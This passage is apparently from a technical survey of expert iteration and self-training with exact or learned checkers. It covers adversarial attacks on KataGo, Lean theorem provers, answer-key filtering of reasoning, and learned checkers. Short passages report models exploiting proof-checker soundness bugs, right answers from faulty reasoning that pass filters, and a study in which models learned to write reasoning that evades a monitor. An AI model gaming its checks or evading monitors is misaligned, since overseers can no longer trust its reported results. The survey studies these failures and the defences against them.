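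In practice the loss is usually much smaller. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the bounds are often conservative and that a few rounds bring most of the improvement. However, *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a case in which policy iteration with a simple linear value estimate can diverge, and finds that lookahead counteracts this.

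The theory fits AlphaZero only loosely. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013) extended such bounds to two opposed players, but *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) still describes the convergence of an efficient two-player version as an open problem. AlphaZero also doesn't discount later results, which means $\gamma = 1$, and the bound is then infinite. Most importantly, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the worst position rather than the average one, so a program can play very well in the positions it usually meets even when $\varepsilon$ is as large as it can be.

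### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs turned out to have such errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

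The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A hand-written rule about passing stopped the attack completely.

The second adversary, called "cyclic", was harder to stop. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions a move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

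KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The search could not correct this error, because it relied on the same mistaken values until it reached far enough ahead to include the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

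Self-play can leave such an error in place, and an exact final result can even reinforce it. If a vulnerable ring appears and neither player sees that it can be captured, the ring survives to the end, and the result supports the estimate that it was safe. Players who don't know about the capture also have no reason to steer towards it. The games that would expose the error are therefore rarely played, even though every game is scored correctly.

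### Three attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

In one of their own defences, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

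| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic training positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic training positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
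| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring.

The failure of the first two defences suggests that a lack of examples in self-play does not fully explain KataGo's weakness. After 2022, its training included cyclic positions, with exact results for the games that started from them. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but not slightly different ones, although people find the variations about equally easy to handle. Correct labels for a neglected kind of position were not enough, because the network did not learn the general rule behind them.

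The vision transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. They didn't test other training methods, so this is still a conjecture.

### How much the attacks prove

The attacks do not show that expert iteration failed at its own task. KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary games, and these positions almost never arise unless someone sets out to create them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The weakness isn't unique to KataGo, though. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move.

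A better argument for optimism is that the defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 positions a move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way to generate varied attacks might let the defender catch up. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. The newest network in these tests, from May 2024, had not reached that point, but later networks may be harder to exploit.

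The other proposal is to change the opponent. AlphaZero-style training only approximates the idealised forms of self-play that, in theory, converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Both groups suggest training against a population of different players, as the StarCraft program AlphaStar did, or using methods designed to find an unexploitable strategy directly, which have worked in poker and Stratego. These methods can take more computing than ordinary self-play, and neither group tried them on Go.

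## Expert iteration in formal theorem proving

Formal mathematics has an exact check, like the final result of a game, but covers a much wider range of problems than games do. A formal proof spells out every step of an argument so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. Its core program, the kernel, checks that the finished proof is valid.

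An accepted proof is correct for the formal statement, but that statement may differ from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \ge 3$, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and has no proof.

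In a training loop, each label is a proof of the formal statement exactly as stated, so $\rho_r$ is zero as long as the checker has no bugs. The loop can still use up its compute on badly written statements or find no proofs.

### One statement through a round

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a prover on statements such as "if $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$." The prover receives the statement and writes a proof as a series of tactics, which are commands that simplify the goal or break it into parts.

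Suppose the model writes 32 proofs. Thirty fail, perhaps because they cite a theorem that doesn't exist or leave a case unproved. The other two expand the right-hand side to $1 + 2x + x^2$. This reduces the goal to $0 \le 2x$, which follows from $x \ge 0$. Lean accepts these two, and they join the training data. The retrained model is more likely to expand powers, so perhaps 15 of its next 32 attempts succeed. The same technique helps with a harder statement, $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$, which the earlier model might never have proved.

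If all 32 attempts had failed, the statement would have added nothing to the training data, and the next model could have become better at proving it only by learning from other statements.

### Statements of graded difficulty

A theorem prover has no opponent that improves along with it, as a game program that plays itself does, and when a statement is too hard, nothing supplies an easier one. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) therefore gave their prover statements of widely varying difficulty and let it progress from easier ones to harder ones.

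The prover was a 774-million-parameter language model already trained on human proofs from Mathlib. In each round it searched for new proofs, trying eight tactics at each of up to 512 points per search. Polu and colleagues then retrained the starting model on the human proofs and every proof found so far. They removed duplicates across rounds, which they found important for keeping the process stable.

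Eight rounds of expert iteration on about 25,000 Mathlib statements, with one search per statement in each round, raised the success rate on held-out library statements from 56.3% to 62.6%. The rate rose by about two percentage points each time the number of rounds doubled, so progress slowed. By the end, the model had produced more than 90% of its training data.

A second experiment tested more directly whether training on easier problems helps a model solve harder ones. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, with difficulty levels from 0 to 6 based on how deeply it nested them. The seed data were 100 proofs at level 1. The loop eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at level 6, while repeated search without retraining the model proved none. The gain was small, but training on easier proofs let the model prove inequalities that repeated search alone had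 not.

Polu and colleagues also wrote formal versions of 327 exercises by hand to prepare the model for competition problems. The model solved 100 of them. Training on the full set of statements raised the success rate on the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, from 25.9% to 29.6% with one search and from 33.6% to 36.6% with 64 searches. This took about 2,000 GPU-days. The model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, which Polu and colleagues considered its main limitation.

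Later work added written reasoning as an improvement step. *Lean-STaR* (2024) had the model write an informal thought before each tactic and reached 45.4%, compared with 43.0% for expert iteration on tactics alone.

### Translating ordinary problems

Writing formal statements by hand is slow, but ordinary mathematics problems are plentiful. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used a language model to translate such problems into formal statements, a task called autoformalization, and then used the statements for expert iteration. The statements don't need to come with proofs, because expert iteration generates the proofs.

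*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this on a large scale. The researchers collected 869,659 problems from exercises, exams and competitions and translated them into Lean. Many translations were trivial, so the researchers had the model rate each one and dropped those with low ratings. Others had contradictory assumptions. One assumed that $z^2 = -1$ for every complex number $z$, which is false for $z = 0$, so any conclusion follows from it. To find such cases, the model tried to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone, so the filter misses any contradiction that the model can't prove.

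After filtering, 712,073 statements remained, and at least 20% were still incorrect. A search for a proof of a false statement runs to its limit and finds nothing. Xin and colleagues therefore searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stopped when either succeeded. If a badly translated statement was false, the proof of its negation could still be a correct training example.

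The researchers repeated translation, search and training until the model stopped improving. The final model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts per problem and 50.0% with 65,536. Making about a thousand times as many attempts therefore raised the success rate by only 3.7 percentage points.

Search also uses most of the computing in training. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) used 1.78 million statements and generated 16 proofs for each in every round. It kept one correct proof for each solved statement and retrained the base model on all the proofs collected so far. Generating the proofs took 6 hours on 64 GPUs, while one pass of training took 12 hours on 4, so the search used eight times as much computing.

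### When every attempt fails

Dong and Ma measured how expert iteration stalls on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 machine-translated statements. When their model had proved 11.4% of a version for Isabelle, another proof checker, they had it write 2.5 million attempted proofs for the remaining 79,000 statements. Only 131 were correct, and training on so few new proofs had almost no effect.

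A success rate of 131 in 2.5 million is about one in 19,000. If a statement has that chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts have a 0.2% chance of finding a proof, and it takes about 44,000 attempts to reach a 90% chance. The real chances vary by statement and are probably practically zero for many, so more attempts at those would be wasted.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) had predicted this kind of stall. Its hypothetical example was a prover trained on 100 theorems from a library of formal proofs, plus Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover would improve until it could handle the 100 theorems and then stop improving, because the set contains no problems of intermediate difficulty between those theorems and the conjecture.

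Some of the apparent stall comes from unprovable statements. Dong and Ma examined 20 random statements that their best Lean prover had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because an assumption was missing. They estimate that the highest possible success rate on the whole collection is between 38.7% and 68.5%. A prover that levels off at 40% may therefore be close to the highest rate possible.

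### Conjectures at the edge of ability

Dong and Ma's remedy was to have the model invent statements it could barely prove. Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses one model in two roles. As conjecturer, the model receives a proved statement and a lemma from its proof, and writes a related statement. For example, it conjectured the harder inequality $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$ from the simpler one above. As prover, it then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in the collection.

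The conjecturer trained only on conjectures that were proved in one to eight of the 32 attempts. Without other conditions, it could meet this target by writing needlessly complicated statements or by repeating one topic. Dong and Ma therefore required the proof to use the given lemma and dropped the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement. They also gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved statements in the collection.

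When only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on the collection succeeded, the prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures. Training on the conjectures also improved its results on the collection. After 48 rounds in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. Those two runs used different models, but STP also did better than expert iteration when both started from the same partly trained model and made the same number of attempts per round.

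The conjectures made training more efficient, and including them in the final training run also raised success rates on two benchmarks outside the collection by about two to three percentage points. However, STP solved only 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, even with 3,200 attempts at each.

Generated conjectures can also drift toward a few topics. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that this tends to happen in STP even when the starting statements are diverse, and that the changing mix of problems can make training unstable. To avoid the instability, Dong and Ma trained the final model from the base model on the initial training data and the correct proofs of statements that the prover had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models the conjecturer as a random walk between related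 theorems and gives conditions under which the prover keeps learning new ones. One condition is that the theorems are connected well enough for the walk to reach them, which would fail if the conjecturer stayed within a few topics.

Proved conjectures can be useful without retraining. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) put earlier theorems and their proofs into the model's input so that the model could reuse their methods. The paper rediscovered a research-level theorem this way.

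### AlphaProof and training on variants

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combined machine-translated statements with a search modelled on AlphaZero's. The team translated about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. A 3-billion-parameter network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained. For each attempt, the system chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove the statement.

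A scheduler directed the search towards problems at the edge of the network's ability. According to Hubert and colleagues, it gave a weight of 1 to new statements and those with mixed results, 0.1 to statements that the prover consistently failed to solve, and 0.001 to those proved twelve times in a row. It never retried disproved statements. Each search began with a budget of 250 simulated steps, which rose by 17% for each recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000. The loop could therefore order problems by difficulty using its own results, without anyone labelling them as easy or hard.

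This main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translations took another 100,000. By the end, the network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 simulations. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more search.

For problems that were still unsolved, Hubert and colleagues ran the whole training loop again on variants of each one. A Gemini language model wrote simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, then variants of the most promising variants, until there were hundreds of thousands for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof trained on these while continuing to attempt the original problem. The table gives the share of problems solved.

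| Method and computing per problem | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants for 500 TPU-days solved about 15 percentage points more of the IMO problems and 17 points more of the Putnam problems than the longer search did, but it used a thousand times as much computing. If search had kept gaining at the rate it did between 2 minutes and 12 hours, a thousandfold increase would have added about 12 points on the IMO problems and 14 on the Putnam problems. The case for training on variants therefore depends on whether search would have levelled off, which is likely for problems that need an idea the network rarely generates.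 The table doesn't include a search at that scale, so it can't show whether this would have happened.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after training for two to three days on variants of each one. Combined with a separate system for geometry, it earned a silver-medal score. Both problems it failed to solve were in combinatorics, which was also its weakest area on past problems. With the largest budget, it solved 20.3% of past combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

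Poor translations may be part of the reason. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the translation system produced a correct formal statement for 81.3% of the algebra problems but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof therefore probably trained on fewer statements that resembled real combinatorics problems. Combinatorics problems may also be harder to prove formally, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

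### Lemmas, feedback and the systems of 2026

When a model can't prove a hard theorem directly, it can also split the theorem into lemmas that it can prove separately. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this. Hubert and colleagues list the model's scores as 88.9% on the miniF2F test but only 5.3% on their Putnam problems, of which AlphaProof solved 27.9% with its shortest search. The systems differ in too many ways for these scores to show how much the lemmas contributed.

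Feedback can also turn a failed attempt into a successful one. OProver-32B retrieves similar proofs, writes an attempt, and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. Its developers used the same cycle in training. The model card on AlphaNeural gives success rates of 93.3% on miniF2F and 11.3% on Putnam problems with 32 attempts, the best on both for provers with downloadable weights that write whole proofs. When the developers removed features one at a time, removing the error messages hurt performance most.

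Many recent systems use a general model instead of a specialised prover. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes several that connect such a model to Lean through software tools, including one built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on open problems. The best agent solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

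The largest results of 2026 go much further. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. Four days after Anthropic announced the proof, OpenAI announced a new result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, with a formal proof. In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, reported a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news page records that Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the hypothesis in early December.

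These results show how much AI can achieve when a checker tests its work, but they are weak evidence about expert iteration. It is unclear how much of the systems' performance comes from training on their own checked proofs, because they also draw on general training, human mathematics and long searches. The experiments by Polu and colleagues and by Dong and Ma are smaller, but they compare runs with and without the relevant kind of training.

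### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A bad translation does little direct harm to training. If Lean accepts the proof, the model still learns valid reasoning, and if the statement is false, a disproof is just as valid. Hubert and colleagues therefore treat every well-formed statement as useful, even though their system correctly translated only 60% of the IMO problems in their test. Bad translations do waste search, however, and make the set of problems less like the intended one.

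The translation system trained partly on its own output. For problems with a trusted formal version, it wrote a new translation, and a weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent. The translations that passed helped expand the training set from about 7,000 examples to 70,000. Even this exact check can pass an unrelated translation, because any two true statements are logically equivalent and the prover can show this if both are easy enough to prove separately. Using a weak prover limits this error to easy problems.

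Mistranslation matters more when people take an accepted proof as the answer to the original question. Xena discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily assume so.

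Experts make such mistakes too. *h1* (2026) cites a correction to a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which had left out the condition that any two points of the space can be separated from each other. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

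The proof checker does not verify every training label. Provers also learn to estimate how hard a goal is, and Polu and colleagues labelled every unproved goal as infinitely far from a proof, even though some were provable and the search had not pursued them. Such labels could steer later searches away from goals the model might have proved. AlphaProof avoids this by training only on successful proofs and disproofs.

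### When the checker itself is wrong

Bugs in the checker are rarer but can be much worse, because a single one may let a model "prove" anything. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that allowed a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of an OpenAI model, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. That bug didn't affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs but, according to the Lean notes for the following week, the other one did.

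Someone had already published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences. A security advisory on Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it, and that tracing the fault took three days. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." This proof apparently exploited a bug in the independent checker too, and a second checker helps only if the same proof can't do that.

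The fault can also lie outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used a flaw in how Lean cuts up strings of text to make it display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct.

In expert iteration, such a bug would be more dangerous than an ordinary wrong label. A prover that stumbled on it could use it to solve every statement, including those it had never been able to prove. Training would reinforce the trick because it always succeeded, and a lack of successful proofs would no longer slow the loop. AlphaProof's final check runs each complete proof through Lean again and allows only three standard axioms. This stops a model from adding its own assumptions, but it doesn't protect against a bug in the kernel.

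A loop that tries both to prove and to disprove statements could reveal an unsound checker with little extra work. It would only have to make both attempts on a sample of statements, including easy ones with known answers. If the checker accepted proofs of both a statement and its negation, it would be unsound.

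## Language models filtered by answer keys and learned checkers

Most questions people ask language models have no formal version that a proof checker could test. Many, such as exam questions, do have a known final answer, and a program can compare the model's answer with this key. The model then supplies only the reasoning. This check guarantees that the final answer of each accepted solution is correct, but the reasoning may still contain errors. It also works only for problems whose answer someone already knows. A learned checker can judge solutions to problems that nobody has solved, but it makes mistakes.

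### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this loop in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for each training question. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the solutions that reached the right answer, and had that copy try the questions again.

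When adding numbers of one to five digits, the model at first got less than 1% of the two-digit problems right. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of all the problems right. It mostly learned shorter sums before longer ones, doing poorly at each length until it was good at the one before. The filter produced this order without anyone imposing it, because only solved problems enter the training data.

The loop stops improving when the model solves no new questions. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, test accuracy reached 10.1% after 36 rounds, and the final model had trained on solutions to only a quarter of the training questions. Zelikman and colleagues then tried "rationalization". For each question the model had failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training. Ten more rounds with these solutions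 raised accuracy only to 10.7%. Rationalization helped more on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop, ReST-EM, on Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, and the researchers kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. The larger model reached 41% on test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped only slightly. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, which suggests that the model was increasingly fitting those problems.

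The two studies found different sources of bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied solutions produced many right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written steps gradually became meaningless and progress stalled. Singh and colleagues sampled varied solutions successfully, but found in preliminary tests that showing the model the answer produced many more solutions with faulty reasoning. The strength of the models may explain the difference. If a weak model rarely reasons correctly, most of the right answers gained from extra samples will have been reached by luck.

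### Reinforcement learning on answer keys

Since then, reinforcement learning with answer keys has become a common way to train reasoning models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much correct supervision it needs. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 percentage points before its training reward levelled off at step 302. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points before its reward levelled off at step 55.

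A model that learns this much from eight problems probably had most of the ability already. The researchers also had to leave out every problem that a model failed in all 16 attempts. The smaller models failed every attempt at the graph problems, so the researchers could train only the larger models on those problems.

They then replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key wrong, test results in most settings stayed close to those with a clean key. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% of the key wrong, while the Llama models got worse results once 50% or more was wrong. The high tolerance may be specific to Qwen, since its models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

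Real answer keys contain errors too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective. A key with that error rate would reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones, but the experiments by Rahman and colleagues suggest that training would usually still work.

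### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect key accepts faulty solutions that happen to reach the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies examples from a model trained only on final answers. In one, the model finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but its final answer is still correct because the question asks for $|x|$. In another, which the paper calls a "miracle step", a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the correct answer, $x = 1003$. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) describes olympiad solutions in which a model tries a few values and gives one as the answer without ruling out the rest. A key accepts such a solution whenever the guess is right.

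Guesses match the answer key much more often on multiple-choice questions than on questions whose answer can be any number. Suppose a model reasons correctly on half of a set of questions with five options and guesses on the rest. Then 60% of its solutions match the key, and a sixth of those are guesses. On harder questions, where the model reasons correctly only 10% of the time, 28% match, and nearly two thirds of those are guesses.

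Yeadon and colleagues measured the problem in recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps, without multiple choice. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. Most of these errors were harmless. The model corrected some, some were in side remarks, and some were too small to change the answer. The main argument failed in only two solutions.

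One of those two concerned how a mute affects a resonance frequency of a violin. The model correctly answered "down", but justified this with a fall in amplitude. The mute does reduce amplitude, but it lowers the resonance frequency by adding mass.

An answer key would therefore give these models fairly clean training data, at least on this kind of question. The exact error rate is uncertain because the physicists and the AI reviewers agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

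Weaker models seem to reach right answers through faulty solutions more often. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that on AIME, a hard school competition, general models had a much higher rate of such solutions than models specialised in mathematics. This fits the multiple-choice example, since the rate depends on how hard the problems are for the particular model. A loop that always works just above the model's level would produce more of these solutions than one that stays on easy problems.

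Some evidence suggests that training spreads the fault. Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether the written reasoning supported each correct answer. In mathematics, the judge found that it did much less often for Llama than for Qwen, although Llama's training reward rose faster. They conclude that Llama was memorising answers. When they first trained a base Llama model on worked reasoning, its reasoning supported its answers more often, and it learned more from later reinforcement learning. Training it only on the final solutions to the same questions mostly failed to produce these improvements. The worked reasoning may also have taught the model better methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sound reasoning.

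### Programs that pass incomplete tests

For programs, a set of tests replaces the answer key. Suppose a program meant to return the largest number in a list starts its running maximum at 0. It passes every test whose list includes a positive number, but returns 0 instead of −3 for a list containing only −3 and −5.

Results in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* indicate how the risk grows with difficulty. The paper reports the average share of tests that a model's programs passed and the share of programs that passed every test. We can use these two figures to estimate how a filter with one randomly chosen test would perform. The numbers below are for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model trained on problems of all difficulty levels.

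| Problem level | Accepted by one random test | Passed every test | Share of accepted programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 37.6% | 22.0% | 59% |
| Interview | 19.9% | 5.0% | 25% |
| Competition | 11.3% | 2.0% | 18% |

Filtering with a single test is an extreme case, and the last row is based on only two successful programs. But filtering this way clearly lets through a larger share of wrong programs on harder problems. Even the full set of tests may miss some bugs.

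When Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on similar problems and on a separate benchmark. They suspect overfitting, because they had only 2,342 training problems. Wrong programs that passed the tests could have contributed, although *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that training did not amplify such programs.

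### A checker trained on easier mathematics

If nobody knows the answers to the harder problems, a model can learn to check solutions by training on easier ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tested this on MATH, which has five difficulty levels. The models trained on solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but had only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The main checker was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

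The simplest use of the checker is weighted voting, in which each solution's vote counts in proportion to the score the checker gives it. If three solutions give 12 with scores of 0.2 each and two give 15 with scores of 0.9 each, 15 wins by 1.8 to 0.6. With 1,024 solutions per problem, this kind of voting brought a 34-billion-parameter model to 52.5% on 500 test problems. Plain majority voting over 256 solutions reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data. The checker's advantage was larger on the hard levels, and even a 7-billion-parameter checker improved the 34-billion-parameter model's answers.

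The approach also worked for code. When a checker trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose to 10.7%, from 3.3% for a single program.

The results were weaker when the checker supplied rewards for training. The table gives the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models, which started from two sets of solutions. People labelled the steps in the first set, and an automatic method labelled those in the second.

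| Training method | Set 1, easy | Set 1, hard | Set 2, easy | Set 2, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ReST-EM on easy problems | 33.2% | 12.6% | 50.4% | 14.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems with the key | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems with the key for easy ones and the checker | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

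Nearly all the improvement came on easy problems. Only about 270 of the test problems were hard, so adding the checker and adding the hard questions each led to about two more hard problems being solved, which could be chance. Training with ReST-EM on easy problems hardly changed the results on hard ones.

With another method, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, adding the hard questions lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. A checker that favoured wrong solutions would have this effect, though a single run can't establish the cause.

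The researchers also used validation problems from all five levels, with known answers, to decide when to stop training. This could hide a later decline, and a loop on problems that nobody has solved couldn't use this method. The experiment increased the difficulty only once, so it doesn't show whether a checker would stay reliable over many rounds, or whether a model could train its next checker on labels that the last one approved.

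Training a model against a checker can also teach the model to evade it. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to write reasoning that evaded the monitor.

### What checkers find without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight language models to find errors in the 237 physics solutions. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. Without the reference answer, the models scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Comparing only the final answer with the key would have scored 0.89, even though this check misses every flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

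The best checker, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 96% of the sound solutions and 27% of the flawed ones. Using it as a filter would therefore multiply the ratio of sound to flawed solutions by about 3.5. If only 10% of the solutions to harder problems were sound and the checker's error rates stayed the same, 28% of the filtered training data would be sound. Filtering with the weaker Qwen3-32B would multiply the ratio by only 1.2.

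Giving the models the answer raised their average score from 0.64 to 0.80, but almost all the extra errors they found were in solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, they found no more errors than before, and perhaps fewer. Tests in which the checker sees the answer therefore overstate how well it can check reasoning.

The researchers then gave seven of the models each flawed solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without a key and 19% with the wrong key. In 177 cases, a model without a key had located the first error exactly, but in 98 of those it passed the solution when given the wrong key.

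A self-labelling loop could easily recreate this situation by using a wrong label from an earlier round as the reference answer. The checker would then tend to approve any reasoning that led to the same wrong answer. It is safer for the checker to judge the reasoning without being told that the proposed label is correct.

### Judges that prefer their own work

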